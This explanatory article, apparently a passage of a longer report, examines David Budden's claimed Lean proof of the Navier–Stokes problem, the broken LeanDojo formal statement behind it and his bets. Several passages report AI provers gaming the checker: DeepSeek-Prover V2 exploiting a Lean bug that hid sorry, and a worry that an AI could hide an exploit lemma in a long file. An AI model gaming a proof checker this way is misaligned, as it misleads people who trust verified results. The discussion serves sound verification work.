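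AI systems can also get past the checker in ways their developers miss. Niels Voss recalled in the same thread that some of the Lean proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a Chinese model built for writing such proofs, were false. They relied on a bug in an old version of Lean. When a command that searches for a useful theorem failed, Lean sometimes put `sorry` in the gap without printing the usual warning. The `#print axioms` command would have exposed the missing proofs. A system trained to get files past a checker tends to learn any method that works, including exploiting bugs.

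Timothy Chow gave Edward Hermann Haeusler as an example of someone who might use Lean in the opposite spirit. Haeusler and Lew Gordeev claim to have proved that NP equals PSPACE, which would be an astonishing result in the theory of computation. Chow doubted the proof, but Haeusler had seemed serious in their correspondence about putting it into Lean. Chow thought Haeusler might concede that the proof was incomplete or wrong "if Lean stubbornly refuses to accept it".

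Budden's prompts may have invited agreement, but he also showed a file to Glazer, accepted coaching and bet money against people who thought he was wrong. He would have had little reason to do any of this if he only wanted agreement. When Lean kept rejecting his code, though, he blamed Mathlib. Olšák had some sympathy with the complaint in Freeman's thread, since Lean is much less convenient for differential equations than ordinary algebra software. But he would have expected an AI system clever enough to solve a Millennium problem to cope with that too.

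## What mathematicians found in the Lean files

Budden's public Lean code consisted of two files and a screenshot. Most of what readers said about it is in Freeman's thread, which quotes a single line of the code, and in a few comments on the Manifold market. Most of the faults are therefore known only from a reader's description.

By Jason Rute's account, the first files used circular reasoning, relied on many axioms and did not compile. Elliot Glazer then coached Budden, who produced a file that compiled but was far from a proof. The screenshot of errors came last.

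### The first files

Budden's first file failed the lightest of the four checks described in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. This check is the blue double tick that normally appears beside a theorem when its proof has worked. The other three, in order, are listing the axioms, using a separate program to run the stored proofs through the kernel again, and using a tool called comparator to test the proof against a statement that somebody trustworthy has written beforehand.

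The first file was full of errors. A single misspelt name can stop a file from compiling and has almost no bearing on the mathematics. But when a definition near the top is broken, every theorem that uses it is broken too, and readers have to check the argument by hand. The Lean code is then no better evidence than an ordinary written proof, and it is harder to read.

The circularity was worse, because fixing the errors would not have removed it. Lean does not let a theorem cite itself, so a circular argument has to come in as an assumption. Here is an invented example, which is not Budden's code:

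```lean
structure ToyFlow where
  maxSpeed : ℝ → ℝ
  bounded : ∃ C : ℝ, ∀ t : ℝ, maxSpeed t ≤ C

theorem never_blows_up (flow : ToyFlow) :
    ∃ C : ℝ, ∀ t : ℝ, flow.maxSpeed t ≤ C :=
  flow.bounded
```

The first three lines define a "flow" as a function that gives the maximum speed at each time, together with a guarantee that this speed stays below some constant $C$. The theorem then states that the maximum speed of every such flow stays below a constant, and its proof uses only that guarantee. The code compiles with Mathlib loaded, and `#print axioms` lists nothing suspicious. But the author has assumed the conclusion, and the equations of fluid motion appear nowhere in the code.

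Nobody in the thread listed the axioms in Budden's early files, so there is no way to tell which ones undermined the proof. Rute's word "circular" suggests that at least some of them resembled the toy example.

One of the public files was named `ns-lite.lean`. In a comment on *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim*, Glazer used it as an example of how people stop reading a file once they find an axiom in it. As far as Glazer could tell, nobody had checked whether `ns-lite.lean` even stated the right problem. The file was probably the first, because the axiom fits Rute's description of the early code, although "lite" might also suit a cut-down later version.

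An unnamed commenter on the same page did look, and thought it clearly did not. The file described various physical quantities of the fluid as functions that take one real number and return one, which Lean writes as `ℝ → ℝ`, but the velocity in Fefferman's problem takes four numbers, three for position and one for time, and returns three.

If the input to such a function is a position, the fluid is one-dimensional. Incompressibility then reads $\partial u/\partial x = 0$, so the whole fluid moves at a single speed at any moment and there is nothing to blow up. More charitably, the input could be a time and the function a total such as the energy $E(t)$, which has one value at each moment. But the file would still have to define the flow in three dimensions and prove that the totals belong to it. If it did neither, its theorems would only be about a few curves. Under either reading, a better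 proof would not fix the problem, because the statement being proved does not describe a three-dimensional flow.

### The line about exp(−2)

The one line that anybody quoted is this:

```lean
have h_exp : Real.exp (-2) < 0.14 := by native_decide
```

The line states, as a step in a longer proof, that $e^{-2}$ is less than 0.14, and it gives `native_decide` as the reason. This is true, since $e^{-2}$ is about 0.1353. Olšák, who quoted the line in Freeman's thread, wrote that Budden had "allegedly" used it, so Olšák may have been relying on someone else's report.

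Lean can determine whether some kinds of statement are true by running a procedure. For example, it can test whether 91 is prime by trying possible divisors. The ordinary tactic `decide` runs the procedure with the kernel checking it, which is safe but slow. `native_decide` runs it as compiled code, which is much faster but requires trusting Lean's compiler as well as its small kernel.

Both tactics need a procedure to run, and ordinary Mathlib has no procedure a computer can execute for deciding inequalities between real numbers. Hoang (2024), a beginner, ran into this in *Real.ofCauchy issue + understanding of uncomputable*. Hoang had defined a function on the real numbers by $f(t) = 2t$ and tried to have Lean evaluate whether $f(2) > 3$. Lean could not do it, even though this only means checking whether 4 is greater than 3.

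The reason is that Mathlib builds each real number as a sequence of fractions that approaches a value, as 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on approaches $\sqrt2$. Jireh Loreaux explained to Hoang that a program can read only finitely many terms, and later terms may behave differently. Yury Kudryashov added that requiring sequences to converge at a known rate would not help. Suppose a program has to determine whether a number is positive and has read $n$ terms, all of them zero. The number may be zero, or the next term may be $1/2^{n+1}$, and the program can't rule out the second case however long it waits. Some pairs of numbers, such as $e^{-2}$ and 0.14, are easy to tell apart, but `native_decide` needs a procedure that works for any pair.

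So the quoted line fails with an error in ordinary Mathlib. Olšák allowed for an exception, "unless you refactor real numbers", and a package listed on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, does roughly that. It gives each number a rising sequence of lower bounds and a falling sequence of upper bounds, and compares two numbers by tightening the bounds until they separate. A check of whether $\sqrt2 = \sqrt2$ runs forever, because the bounds never separate. The package covers the exponential function, and one of its examples uses `native_decide` to prove that $|\sqrt3 - 2e/\pi| < 0.002$. Nobody in the thread suggested that Budden had loaded this package.

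A correct proof is short. Because $-2 = 2 \times (-1)$,

$$e^{-2} = \left(e^{-1}\right)^2.$$

Mathlib already contains a proved theorem that $e^{-1} < 0.3678794412$. Both sides are positive, so squaring keeps the inequality:

$$e^{-2} < 0.3678794412^2 \approx 0.13534 < 0.14.$$

The last comparison is between two decimals, which Lean can settle by arithmetic. Snir Broshi posted a proof along these lines, using three short commands, in the thread an hour and a half after Olšák quoted the faulty one.

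On its own, this was a small fault, because the fact was true and a competent user could repair the line in minutes. But it adds some weight to Olšák's suspicion that nobody had run the file.

Readers disagreed about how serious a problem the use of `native_decide` was. Rute thought someone on X who was very worried about it was overreacting, because the tactic has practical uses, it sometimes serves as a first step towards a better proof, and the code wasn't compiling anyway. Glazer called it "a yellow flag rather than a red flag" but thought the criticism fair, because anyone who claims to have proved a famous conjecture in Lean has a duty to meet the highest standards.

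Rute was right that `native_decide` did not invalidate the file, but Glazer's standard is close to the official one. The Lean Language Reference divides proofs into honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, and "malicious" ones, which need the strictest checking. It puts AI-written proofs that no person has reviewed in the second group, whatever their author intended. When native evaluation and the kernel disagree about a calculation, someone can use the discrepancy to prove a false statement. On the same weekend as Budden's first posts, GasStationManager sensibly proposed accepting a use of `native_decide` once someone has proved the same fact in Lean without it. Broshi's proof does this for the line about $e^{-2}$.

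Lean's developers have since made such steps easier to find. Until early 2026, a proof that used native evaluation showed the same general-purpose axiom no matter how many unchecked calculations it relied on. Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* that each calculation would get its own named axiom, which readers can click to reach the command that produced it.

### The file that compiled

After Glazer's coaching, one file passed the computer's check. Olšák did not know enough about differential equations to say how hard its basic results had been to formalise. Rute called the file "quite incomplete" and was clear that it did not solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

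Lean projects are often incomplete, and they commonly start as files of correct lemmas. But Lean checks only the theorems in the file. If the final theorem is missing, successful compilation is no evidence that the author can prove it.

Rute also thought the file used "the sup norm when he meant to use the L2 norm". A norm is a way of measuring size. Rute did not elaborate, and his remark could describe either of two mistakes, one much more serious than the other.

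The milder one concerns a single velocity vector, say $(3, 4, 0)$. Its L2 norm is its ordinary length, $\sqrt{3^2+4^2+0^2} = 5$. Its sup norm, or maximum norm, is its largest component, 4. A Lean user can easily pick the wrong norm by accident, because Mathlib gives a plain list of coordinates the maximum norm by default, and the ordinary length requires a construction called `WithLp`.

The mistake doesn't affect whether a flow's energy is bounded, because the length of a vector in three dimensions is between 1 and $\sqrt3$ times its largest component. But it would make the energy depend on the choice of axes. For example, rotating the vector $(1,0,0)$ by 45 degrees reduces its largest component from 1 to about 0.71. The calculation showing that energy never increases would also fail, since it relies on the square of the speed being $u \cdot u$. An author who noticed the mistake could fix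 it by changing the type of the vectors and repairing whatever broke.

Confusing the L2 norm with the sup norm would be more serious if it happened for the flow as a whole. There, the L2 norm is the square root of twice the energy, and the sup norm is the highest speed anywhere in the fluid. A bound on the highest speed is enough to prove smoothness. If a file assumed that bound where its author meant a bound on the energy, it would have assumed what it was supposed to prove.

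Rute's casual tone and Mathlib's default both suggest the milder mistake. If so, the file that compiled was probably not `ns-lite.lean`, because the two norms are the same for a single real number and could not have been confused.

The early Lean files were worse than "a little bit shaky", which is how Jones, in Learning Library's transcript, says the mathematicians who looked at the proof regarded it. That description also misses the main defect of the later file, which was how little it proved.

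### Budden's complaint about versions

When Budden blamed Mathlib in early January, one of his main complaints, according to Rute, was that his copy of Lean was incompatible with the one in the web editor, even though both version numbers began with 4. Glazer had been urging him to make his code run in the web editor so that others could check it easily.

Eric Wieser saw two possible explanations. Budden might have had the same version of Lean in both places, in which case the difference lay in Mathlib, which changes separately. Or he might have had two different versions and expected them to be compatible because both started with 4. Many software projects guarantee that a program written for version 4.1 will still run on version 4.2, but as Wieser understood it, Lean does not. The release notes in The Lean Language Reference support this, since those for one version 4 release include a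 section headed "Breaking Changes".

Wieser thought the second explanation more likely because the errors Budden was getting came from a recent change to `WithLp`, the construction that lets a user choose between the maximum norm and ordinary length. *Writing a delaborator for WithLp.toLp* (Marion, 2025) described the change in October, while it was under way. Before the change, Lean often let users treat a plain list of coordinates and a vector with ordinary length as the same thing. Afterwards, users had to convert one into the other explicitly, and code that treated them as the same stopped compiling.

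So the grievance had some basis. Other people who write Lean with chatbots have had the same trouble. In *Formalizing a ring theorem with Lean 4 and Claude*, Cook asked Anthropic's Claude to formalise a theorem in algebra and did nothing except paste the error messages back in. The first attempt did not build, and he attributed many of the errors to things having moved within Mathlib. After 11 rounds he had a file with five uses of `sorry`. Claude offered to remove three of them, but the resulting code did not build. Given this much difficulty with routine algebra, Budden's frustration with differential equations is easy to believe.

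In Freeman's thread, Wieser mocked the complaint, suggesting Budden had found that Lean "makes it too hard to get away with writing nonsense". Olšák, who partly agreed with Budden, replied that it was easy to make fun. Rute was less sympathetic and doubted that anybody would help Budden with the versions, given his behavior.

Wieser suggested that the editor show which copy of Mathlib a file is using when the user points at the line that loads it. Replying for the editor's developers a week later, Marc Huisinga said he preferred a separate command and did not think either feature would have prevented "the Budden situation".

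He was probably right. Mismatched versions can make code that runs on one machine fail on another, but they don't affect whether an argument assumes its own conclusion or whether a file describes a fluid in three dimensions.

### Whether to respond at all

Kevin Buzzard, who had dismissed the claim on its first day, called everything since then "nothing but noise". When people in Freeman's thread began discussing the terms of Budden's bet, he maintained that there was no Lean code and therefore no story for the forum.

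Alex Kontorovich refused to engage on X but asked the others whether this was a mistake. Eric Vergo guessed that this affair would pass, but warned that problems people hope will go away tend to cause serious trouble when they don't. Artie Khovanov suggested that mathematicians with some standing could brief journalists off the record and tell them bluntly what was going on. The press would then hear an expert view without anyone having to break the academic habit of staying out of public quarrels, which Khovanov thought badly suited to the way news now spreads.

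Silence did have a drawback, since a journalist who gets no answer from specialists can quote only the claimant and the claimant's critics on X. But specialists had responded to Budden. Vergo pointed out that when Budden shared files, people, including some members of the forum, replied on X with the obvious flaws. Glazer's coaching arguably achieved more than any rebuttal could have, because it replaced a file so full of errors that its meaning was unclear with one that compiled and let anybody see how much was missing.

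Budden was working from a defective formal statement of the problem. Tomas Skrivan worried that Budden might post a long file that compiled and was full of impressive mathematics, but in which an AI had quietly exploited the defect somewhere in the middle. Skrivan thought this might make Lean look bad. Buzzard doubted it, because there were already plenty of Lean projects online that claimed all sorts of nonsense.

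Rute wasn't worried either, at least about famous problems. He expected so many people to examine a claimed Millennium proof that they would soon reduce it to either interesting mathematics or "trivial broken Lean", and he expected no journal or prize committee to act before they had finished. He worried more about minor theorems that nobody would examine so closely. Vergo thought that even if good checking tools were widely used, the community would have more AI-written proofs than it could handle.

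## The faulty formal statement he was working from

On 2 January 2026, Tomas Skrivan looked up the formal statement that Budden said he was using, which came from a public LeanDojo repository of all seven Millennium problems. In less than four hours, Skrivan and Mirek Olšák showed in Freeman's thread that the repository's version of the Navier–Stokes problem was broken, with faults unrelated to fluids.

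Budden had not written the statement and may not have chosen it. Jason Rute said Elliot Glazer was the one pushing for its use. Glazer replied that he had said on X that the LeanDojo statements needed more scrutiny, and that he had hoped the people behind Mathlib would get involved. Budden's public file `ns-lite.lean` seems to use different definitions, since its physical quantities depend on a single number.

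### Where the statement came from

Joseph (2025) announced the repository on the Lean forum in March 2025, in *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems*. He warned that he was not a mathematician and asked for corrections. The project's introduction, LeanDojo's *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems in Lean4*, rated each problem out of five stars and gave Navier–Stokes in the whole of space five, meaning "Complete". Glazer later called this rating "quite irresponsible". The introduction explained that the stars measured whether the necessary definitions had been written, assuming they were correct, but a reader could easily take five stars beside a Millennium problem as a mark of accuracy.

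Skrivan remembered the repository as mostly AI-generated. Joseph listed GitHub Copilot, running Anthropic's Claude, among his tools, but did not say how much of the Navier–Stokes code it wrote. He had asked friends who worked on differential equations to check that code.

The final statement had this form:

```lean
def MillenniumProblemStatement : Prop :=
  (∀ p : MillenniumProblem, ExistenceOfSmoothSolution p) ∨
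  (∃ p : MillenniumProblem, BreakdownOfSmoothSolution p)
```

Here `p` is a set-up for the fluid, including its starting velocity. The code states that either every set-up has a smooth solution for all time or at least one does not. Forum members noticed in the first two days that a correct version of this would follow from logic alone. Johan Commelin told Joseph that a proof must therefore begin by choosing which alternative to prove, though Lean does not enforce this rule.

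### A real number that had to be infinite

In LeanDojo's code, every solution came with a number `T`, the time until which it lasted. The definition of existence was:

```lean
def ExistenceOfSmoothSolution (p : MillenniumProblem) : Prop :=
  ∃ sol : SmoothSolution p.nse, sol.T = (⊤ : WithTop ℝ)
```

The symbol `⊤` stands for infinity, and `WithTop ℝ` is the real numbers with infinity added. The definition therefore requires a solution whose `T` is infinite. But another part of the code declared `T` to be a real number. Lean compares the two by converting `T` into the larger number system, where it remains finite, so the equation is false for every solution.

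Skrivan spotted this on his phone, where he could not write the proof. Olšák downloaded the repository and wrote one that compiled. Slightly shortened, it is:

```lean
theorem no_smooth_solution (p : MillenniumProblem) :
    ¬ ExistenceOfSmoothSolution p := by
  rintro ⟨sol, h⟩
  simp at h
```

The third line supposes that a solution `sol` exists and that its `T` equals infinity, and names this equation `h`. The command `simp`, Lean's general-purpose simplifier, reduces `h` to a contradiction. Eric Wieser suggested replacing the whole proof with the single word `nofun`.

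Under this definition, even a fluid that sits still forever has no smooth solution. Olšák did not think this alone made the problem trivial. It ruled out existence and left only the breakdown half of the "or", but if that half was stated correctly, a solver would still have to prove that some flow blows up.

### A domain that could be empty

LeanDojo's code defined breakdown to mean, roughly, that some smooth solution lasts until a time `T` and no smooth solution lasts longer. Refuting breakdown requires taking any such solution and producing a smooth one that lasts longer. With correct definitions, this is the central difficulty in proving smoothness.

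Each solution also had a domain, the set of points in space and time where the equations had to hold:

```lean
domain : Set (Euc ℝ (n+1)) := {x | 0 ≤ x 0 ∧ x 0 < T}
```

A point has one coordinate for time, written `x 0`, and `n` for space. The set in braces is all of space from time 0 up to `T`, as the author intended. But in this position `:=` only sets a default value, which applies when nobody supplies another. A smaller, invented example has the same mistake:

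```lean
structure Tank where
  depth : Nat
  water : Nat := depth

def drained : Tank := { depth := 5, water := 0 }
```

The third line makes a tank full only if its description leaves out the water level, so Lean accepts the empty tank on the last line. A rule that every tank must be full would need another field, such as `full : water = depth`. Anyone describing a tank would then have to prove that the two numbers were equal, which is impossible for `drained`.

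Skrivan proposed choosing the empty set as the fluid's domain, and Olšák turned the idea into a proof. Its central step, abridged, is:

```lean
{ sol with
    domain := ∅
    T := sol.T + 1
    momentum_equation := by simp
    -- the other conditions follow in the same way
}
```

The construction copies an existing solution, empties its domain and adds one to its final time. The equation of motion, incompressibility and smoothness only have to hold at points in the domain. Since the domain now has no points, all these conditions hold automatically. The altered solution counts as smooth and lasts longer than the original, so under the formal statement breakdown never happens.

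Skrivan had pointed out this trick on 18 March 2025, the day after Joseph's announcement, and remarked that somebody could use it to claim the million dollars. Kim Morrison had explained in the same thread that a default can be overridden with anything. Joseph asked what the best fix would be, but nobody in the thread answered him, and the loophole was still open more than nine months later.

### What the two proofs establish together

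Olšák then posted what he jokingly called his "full end-to-end Lean solution" of the problem and told readers to forget Budden and invest in his own AI company, "if I had one". Wieser said he would put shortened versions of the proofs in a public repository named `navier-stokes-misformalization`. Olšák had deliberately left out any warning that his file was not a real solution, but he thought the published version should explain the mistakes the proof relied on.

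Together, the two theorems show that LeanDojo's statement is trivially false. Existence fails for every set-up, including a fluid at rest, and breakdown also fails for every set-up, which makes both halves of the "or" false. A correct version of the statement would have been trivially true.

So nobody could have proved the statement Budden said he was working from, unless Lean had a bug. Even a correct proof of smoothness would have failed where `T` had to equal infinity. None of Budden's reported complaints was about this problem, which fits Rute's view that he never had anything close to a complete Lean proof.

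*AI4SLT* (2026), a project that used AI to formalise statistical learning theory, reports three wrong statements that had survived repeated checks by the AI. Each time, the AI kept leaving `sorry` in the proof and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites, until a person found a counterexample to the statement. The paper recommends rechecking the statement when a `sorry` will not go away.

LeanDojo's definitions could still have produced an impressive-looking result. Olšák named his second theorem `no_breakdown`, which in plain English is what Budden had apparently claimed, and its proof contains no `sorry` and declares no axiom. Someone could equally have used `no_smooth_solution` to claim a blow-up.

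### Could an AI hide the trick in a long proof?

The empty domain illustrates how the hidden exploit Skrivan worried about could work. A genuine proof of smoothness might well contain a lemma that any smooth solution lasting until time $T$ can be continued past $T$. With LeanDojo's definitions, the empty-domain trick proves a similar-looking lemma in a few lines. An AI could put that lemma in the middle of a long file, among correct estimates of energy and vorticity that the final theorem never needed. Someone who read a few pages at random would find real mathematics, and `#print axioms` would not reveal the problem.

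The AI would not have to intend any deception. Eric Vergo expected such behavior from systems trained to get proofs past the checker.

The history of the LeanDojo repository supports Rute's view that people would catch such a trick in a claimed Millennium proof but might miss it in a minor theorem. When Budden's claim drew attention to the repository, two people found both exploits in one sitting. Before that, one of the faults had gone unfixed for months even though an expert had publicly described it.

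Automatic tools would not have removed the need for that attention. Comparator can detect that an author has changed the theorem, but not that the trusted statement was wrong from the start. In his late-December thread on standards, Rute had listed LeanDojo's repository among those that came close to supplying suitable statements, but warned that any such statement might be misformalised. If a referee had loaded the repository's definitions and asked for a proof of `no_breakdown`, Olšák's few lines should have passed.

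A lesser-known result may have no standard statement to compare with. Timothy Chow said in the same discussion that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matched some "random" lemma in a preprint, even with an honest and helpful author. Boris Alexeev considered misformalisation the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

Later evidence suggests that Rute was right to worry about minor theorems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on about 10,000 Lean problems from five collections that developers use to test AI provers. The checks flagged 4,833 possible faults. The computer could certify 398 of these, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that a theorem's assumptions contradicted each other. Some of the collections overlap, so these figures are not error rates.

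One faulty problem required that a pattern not repeat at any interval shorter than some number $N$, but Lean could easily prove that it did. The assumptions were impossible to satisfy, so any conclusion followed from them, much as every condition held on LeanDojo's empty domain. AI developers use these collections heavily, so a lemma in an ordinary preprint has probably had less scrutiny than their problems.

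An error in a formal statement does not always invalidate the result. Alexeev used the AI system Aristotle to prove an Erdős problem from a Lean statement that mistakenly included an extra assumption. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper describing Google DeepMind's collection of the same name, the proof never used that assumption, so Aristotle had proved the intended theorem.

### Repairing the statement

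On 3 January Rute recommended reporting the fault to LeanDojo and putting a correct statement somewhere more official. Olšák hesitated to report it. He and Skrivan had found three flaws before looking at the deeper mathematics, so he suspected experts would have to rewrite the whole statement. Wieser thought a report would be valuable anyway, and Olšák filed one that day.

LeanDojo closed the empty-domain loophole in April 2026, more than a year after Skrivan first described it. The project's current introduction, *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, also records that the combined "or" statement was removed in June, restored in July and removed again in September. A review that month found serious faults in the formal statements of other problems. Kevin Buzzard showed that LeanDojo's version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, was true only because the objects it described had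 no points. LeanDojo now lists Fefferman's four statements separately and warns users that its Hodge and Yang–Mills statements are not valid targets.

The repository also keeps a proof of the combined Navier–Stokes statement, to show why that statement is useless as a target. The proof needs slightly more than logic, because if A fails, it fails at some particular viscosity $\nu$, whereas C requires a breakdown at every viscosity. But if $u(x,t)$ is a solution with viscosity $\nu$ and no force, then $\mu\,u(x,\mu t)$ is a solution with viscosity $\mu\nu$ for any $\mu > 0$, so a breakdown at one viscosity gives a breakdown at every other.

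Skrivan took up Rute's other suggestion and drafted a new statement for Formal Conjectures. His draft dropped both `T` and the adjustable domain, and simply required the equations to hold everywhere in space at all positive times. But it had a serious fault of its own. It required the starting velocity to be smooth and to die away at infinity, but not to be incompressible. Consider the starting velocity

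$$u_0(x) = x\,e^{-|x|^2},$$

which points away from the origin in every direction. Its divergence there is 3, so more fluid leaves a small region around the origin than enters it. A solution has to be incompressible at every later time and smooth all the way back to time zero, so it must be incompressible at the start as well. This starting velocity therefore has no solution, which would have proved the draft's version of breakdown without any hard mathematics. Nobody in the thread mentioned the omission.

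Skrivan also had to decide how to ask for one answer out of several. Yaël Dillies suggested the collection's usual format for open questions, in which the solver fills in "true" or "false" and proves the answer. This works for a statement and its negation, but C is not the negation of A. Wieser suggested following the official description and writing its four statements separately. Olšák agreed, and Skrivan submitted the four statements a little over an hour after posting his draft.

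The collection now contains four theorems that follow Fefferman's text closely and include the condition missing from the draft. They also limit how fast the force can change in time, whereas the draft limited only how it varies in space. The definitions come with short test results, such as one confirming that a flow with the same velocity everywhere has zero divergence.

These precautions reduce the risk of another mistake but cannot eliminate it. *Formal Conjectures* reports that contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations in its collection of 7,559 statements. An audit of 100 statements found 14 that did not faithfully express the intended problem, although only three of these weakened the claim. The maintainers regularly have AI provers try to prove or disprove the statements, and this mostly uncovers misformalisations. When somebody proves an open conjecture, a person checks that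 the formal statement means what it should.

The Lean proof released with OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) used the collection's versions of Navier–Stokes theorems C and D, changing only technical details such as imports and notation.

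## The bets, their terms and their outcome

Budden's public bets on his proof reportedly came to $45,000, but only one stake, of $10,000, has documented terms. It is unclear who took the other side of the remaining $35,000, at what odds and with what deadlines. The total may include money that other people bet against him.

Two of Budden's opponents are known by name. The rules of the Manifold market *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* mention his "bet with Marcus Hutter and Isaac King". Hutter is a theorist of artificial intelligence. The singular "bet" suggests that both men took the other side of one wager, though the market's creator may have combined two. The creator gave no stakes or odds. In Learning Library's transcript, Jones also mentions a single public bet, of $10,000. This is probably the bet with Hutter, King or both, but nobody says so outright. There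 may have been a smaller offer too, since Eric Wieser's remark about the money to be made from Budden included "at least a $1k charity donation", which he did not explain.

### What Budden had to do to win

In Freeman's thread, Timothy Chow quoted the main clause of the $10,000 bet, which was that Budden would "upload a paper to arXiv.org during the calendar year 2025" that solved the problem. According to Mirek Olšák's summary of the terms, the Clay Mathematics Institute also had to recognise that paper as a solution.

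Neither condition mentions Lean. Budden could have won with a correct paper alone, but he would have lost if he had posted a flawless Lean file on 31 December and no paper. The Lean files that critics criticised mattered to the bet only as a sign of whether a good paper was coming.

Budden could lose on 31 December 2025 but could not realistically win before 2028. arXiv does not referee papers, so an upload there would not normally start the two-year wait in Clay's rules. Even if a suitable journal had published the paper on the day he uploaded it, the wait would have run to the end of 2027, and a committee would still have had to report. Clay has awarded only one Millennium prize, which it announced in 2010 for the proof of the Poincaré conjecture that Grigori Perelman had posted on arXiv in 2002 and 2003.

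Bets with less demanding terms can be settled sooner. The creator of *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* required only that experts in the field agree, and ruled that neither journal publication nor the Clay prize was necessary. Someone then has to decide which experts count, but the question can be settled in months.

Relying on Clay also gave Budden a way to stall. If he had uploaded a flawed paper on 31 December, his opponents would have objected that it solved nothing, but Clay, the agreed judge, takes no submissions and doesn't have to explain itself, so it might never have ruled. Neither Chow nor Olšák mentioned a date by which Clay had to act, so a bad paper might have delayed payment for years. Budden apparently didn't try this, since Kevin Buzzard was still referring to "a non-existing arxiv paper" on 3 January. That counts slightly against the idea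 that Budden was gaming the terms, although he may simply have had nothing to upload.

### Whether a rejected paper would count

On 2 January Chow noticed that the bet might collapse for what he called a "silly" reason if Budden submitted his paper on time but arXiv's moderators turned it down. Moderators look at papers before they appear, and some of Chow's own had waited weeks. Authors who are new to a field may also need an established author to endorse them. Chow had sometimes struggled to find an endorser, and Budden, whose known papers were in computing, might have had the same trouble with a paper on differential equations.

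Ruben Van de Velde asked whether the terms required the paper to be uploaded or published in 2025. The word was "upload", so Chow saw no problem if Budden sent the paper in December and arXiv accepted it in January. It was less clear what would happen if arXiv rejected it. Olšák read the clause as requiring only that Budden submit the paper, so if arXiv rejected it, Budden could publish the same solution elsewhere and still win once Clay recognised it. Chow thought this reasonable, but pointed out that the terms did not use the word "submit", and that it was just as reasonable to hold that a paper that never appears on arXiv has not been uploaded to it.

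Chow's reading is closer to how people use the word, while Olšák's better fits the purpose of the bet, which presumably wasn't to predict arXiv's moderation decisions. But the difference matters only if the rejected paper was correct. If it was wrong, Clay would never recognise it, and Budden would lose under either reading.

### Did he lose, and did he pay?

The evidence indicates that Budden lost the $10,000 bet when 2025 ended. Nobody on the forum had seen a paper or heard that arXiv had rejected one, and on 5 January he was still promising to finish the Lean proof. He would have won only if, before the deadline, he had uploaded a correct paper that nobody knew about.

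It is unclear whether he paid. The forum members kept discussing him until 12 January without mentioning a payment or a refusal. The outcome of any other bets within the $45,000 is also unclear, but he lost those too if they had the same deadline.

### How traders expected the claim to fail

Unlike the bet, which covered only whether Budden would succeed, the Manifold market also covered what would go wrong if he didn't. On 24 December 2025, a week before the deadline, the prices were as follows.

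| Outcome | Chance | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| No proof, or code that doesn't compile | 35% | No complete Lean proof that compiles by the end of January 2026 |
| Incomplete proof | 31% | Code that compiles but relies on `sorry`, unproved axioms or missing lemmas |
| Wrong problem | 24% | Code that compiles but states a trivial, different or already solved problem |
| Mathematical error or other issue | 6% | Any failure that fits nowhere else |
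| Lean bug | 3% | An invalid proof that passes because of a fault in Lean |
| Validated as correct | 2% | A proof that mathematicians accept and that wins Budden his bet |

The figures add up to 101% because of rounding. Traders thought a bug in Lean was at least as likely as a correct proof. They gave a combined nine-in-ten chance to the three most ordinary ways for a Lean proof to fail, but were much less sure which of the three would occur.

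The rules caused part of that uncertainty. A trader, Bolton Bailey, asked what would happen if a file used `native_decide`, the command that relies on compiled code, and also stated the wrong problem. Elliot Glazer wanted the axiom to decide it, because a computer can find an axiom automatically. The market's creator agreed that an unsound axiom brought in by `native_decide` would make a proof incomplete, but ruled that a wrong statement was the more basic failure, because somebody who formalises the wrong problem has not attempted the real one. Glazer objected that readers tend to stop reading when they reach the axiom, as they had with `ns-lite.lean`, and the creator added an exception under which the axiom would decide if nobody checked the statement.

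After that, the same file could count as incomplete or as the wrong problem, depending on whether anyone read it. The 31% and the 24% were therefore partly forecasts of whether anyone would. Tomas Skrivan suggested posting Olšák's first proof against LeanDojo's statement on the market's page, but Olšák doubted there was anything meaningful to add to "Budden's show".

How the creator finally resolved the market is unclear. The rules point towards "no proof", since Budden needed a complete proof by the end of January and the file that compiled was missing most of its lemmas. But the creator had also promised to judge the best version, and that file fits the option for an incomplete proof nearly as well.

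### What a stake of $10,000 says about belief

If the market's 2% was right, the bet was a terrible investment. Suppose Budden had made it at even money, so that he would gain $10,000 if he won and lose $10,000 if he didn't. His average result would be

$$0.02 \times 10{,}000 - 0.98 \times 10{,}000 = -9{,}600$$

dollars. The real odds are not documented, but they would have had to be extraordinary to make the bet fair. At a 2% chance of success, his opponents would have needed to put up $490,000 against his $10,000.

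Even 2% was probably too high. To win the bet, Budden needed a correct proof, a paper on arXiv within a week, and Clay's recognition years later. Prices this low also tend to stay where they are, because a trader who bets against a 2% outcome has to commit 98 units of play money to earn 2.

Budden presumably put his chances much higher. Unless he had something else to gain, an even-money bet made sense only if he thought success more likely than failure. The usual argument for taking bets seriously is that people are less inclined to stake $10,000 on a proof they don't believe in than to announce one.

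The argument weakens if the bet brings other benefits. Let $B$ be the value to Budden, in dollars, of the attention that the bet attracted, whether he won or lost. He would then break even when his chance of success was

$$p = \frac{10{,}000 - B}{20{,}000}.$$

This is 50% with $B = 0$, 25% with $B = 5{,}000$ and 2% with $B = 9{,}600$. Someone who privately agreed with the traders could therefore have made the bet without expecting to be worse off. For the founder of a new company, $9,600 is not much to pay for two weeks of attention from mathematicians, journalists and commentators. Nobody has shown that Budden thought this way, but the bet is consistent with it.

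Budden is unlikely to have made the bet for the winnings. If he had a correct proof, the Clay prize would eventually bring him $1 million, and another $10,000 would add only 1%. A bet of that size is more useful for getting doubters to listen, which would help him whether he was sincere or promoting himself. A stake he could not easily afford, or an offer of long odds, would have been stronger evidence that he believed his claim. Someone who is 95% sure of a proof should be willing to risk $10,000 to win $1,000, since that bet earns $450 on average.

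Being sincere would not have made the proof any better. A bet reflects how confident the bettor is, and if Budden's confidence came from chatbots that had approved his work, his stake provided no evidence for the proof beyond their approval.

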